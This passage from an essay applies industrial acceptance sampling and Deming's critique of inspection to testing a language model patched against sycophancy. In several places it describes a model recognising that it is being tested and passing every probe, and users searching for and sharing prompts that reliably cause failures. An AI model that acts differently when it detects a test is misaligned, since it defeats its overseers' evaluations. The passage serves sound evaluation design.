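GPT-5.2 recognised at least 98.9% of traditional test samples when OpenAI asked it to. A model that isn't asked may recognise fewer, but it may also recognise some without mentioning it.

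The loss is worse if the model judges only once, for the whole test, whether it is being tested. Suppose a bad patched model has a 10% chance of detecting the test and then passing every probe. It will have a clean run at least 10% of the time, so a clean run can raise the odds that the model is good by at most a factor of ten, however many probes there are. Kaur makes the same argument in general terms, using information theory.

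The best available remedy is to take probes from real conversations, which GPT-5.2 seldom mistook for tests. Developers can also check the model's reasoning for mentions of a test. In the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one reply suggests that the paired-documents method could also measure sycophancy, but the researchers have not tried this.

### Users can look for the defect

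A buyer of bolts comes across the bad ones by chance, so the average defect rate is a good guide to how many will cause trouble. But users of a language model can search for prompts that make it fail and share them.

Suppose the patched model always accepts a false correction in one wording, which one user in 100,000 uses. A random test would almost certainly miss it. If the wording then spreads online as a joke and accounts for one false correction in 200, the overall failure rate rises to at least 0.5%, above the 0.30% bound, although the model has not changed. Kaur notes that a harm rate depends on how people try to elicit the harm and who decides what counts as harm, as well as on the model.

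A determined user needs only one prompt that causes a failure, however rarely ordinary prompts cause one. Kaur points out that a single reproduced failure shows that such a prompt exists, whereas a clean run of any length is almost no evidence that none does. A developer who expects people to search for failures should therefore report the results of adaptive attacks separately.

### Some failures do far more harm than others

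An AQL treats every defect within a class as equally bad. *Acceptable Losses?* (Ouellette, 2008) questions whether any defect rate is acceptable, since a soldier whose ammunition fails to fire would not think so. Factories can sort defects into classes in advance because a bolt can fail in only a limited number of ways. A model's replies are open-ended, so its failures are much harder to sort in advance.

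A rare failure can also matter more than a common one. Suppose the patched model accepts 0.3% of false corrections about geography and 0.01% of those about medicines, and a failure about medicines is 1,000 times as harmful. Then a false correction about medicines carries about 33 times as much expected harm as one about geography. Yet if a test used equal numbers of both, geography would account for almost all of the overall failure rate. The separate tests suggested earlier avoid this problem, but the developer has to decide which requests belong in each test before seeing the replies.

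### Deming's objection to inspection

Deming also criticized acceptance sampling within industry, writing that it "does not build quality that is not already there". He attributed roughly 85% of production trouble to the system, such as poor design or inadequate training, and 15% to particular workers or machines. These figures came from his experience, not a survey. Inspection removes some bad items but does not change the system that produced them.

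The goblin habit fits this description well because a reward signal caused it. A developer who patched each model and tested the patch would have had to repeat the work on the next model. If the invented model gives in to users because its original training rewarded pleasing them, next year's model probably will too.

Deming derived a rule for stable processes that leaves no role for sampling. Michel Baudin's blog's *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) gives it as a break-even defect rate:

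break-even rate = cost of inspecting one item / cost of accepting a defective one

It pays to inspect every item if the failure rate is above the break-even rate, and none if it is below. For a model, inspecting every item means checking each reply before the user sees it. If a check costs a tenth of a cent and a failure costs 50 cents, the break-even rate is 0.2%. The unpatched model fails on 8% of false corrections, so it pays to check all its replies to them. The clean run is consistent with any failure rate up to 0.30%, so we can't tell from it whether checking is still worthwhile after the patch.

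The rule assumes that the checks are always right. Michel Baudin also writes on his blog that the cost of accepting a defective item is hard to estimate because it is mostly damage to a company's reputation. Deming hoped that better processes would make full inspection unnecessary, but Papadakis describes several manufacturing cases where it was still necessary after a long time.

In the comments on *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1*, Wheeler (2014) says that judging a batch afterwards is never as good as knowing what happened while it was being made. He mentions a plant that checked six pieces out of every 72,000 and accepted the batch if all six were good. A batch with 1% defects would pass that test 94% of the time. For a patch, the equivalent of knowing how the batch was made is examining the training data and reward signals. Højmark and colleagues similarly recommend checking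 for reward-seeking during training, not only after deployment.

A patch still needs a final test. Deming himself called acceptance sampling an important method for deciding what to do with products already on hand, and a developer with a finished patch faces the same kind of decision.

### What still works

The OC curve is as valid for a model as for a batch of bolts if the probes are independent draws from a source the developer has described and the model responds to them as it would to real requests. Under those conditions, stating the producer's and consumer's risks is also still useful.

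Keeping the sample sealed matters more for models than for bolts because a model, unlike a bolt, can learn from the probes. Fixing the rules in advance also matters more, since a developer can revise a patch and rerun a test within hours. Deming wanted a subject expert to state, before the experiment, how large a difference would be worth acting on. Kaur likewise argues that a laboratory can work out, before running the test, what it could claim from a clean result.

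Deming also thought a large difference was worth knowing about even if the test conditions would never recur, as long as the experimenter had assigned the treatments at random. The fall from 80 failures to none on the same probes is worth knowing about in this sense, although it doesn't show how the patched model will behave with real users.
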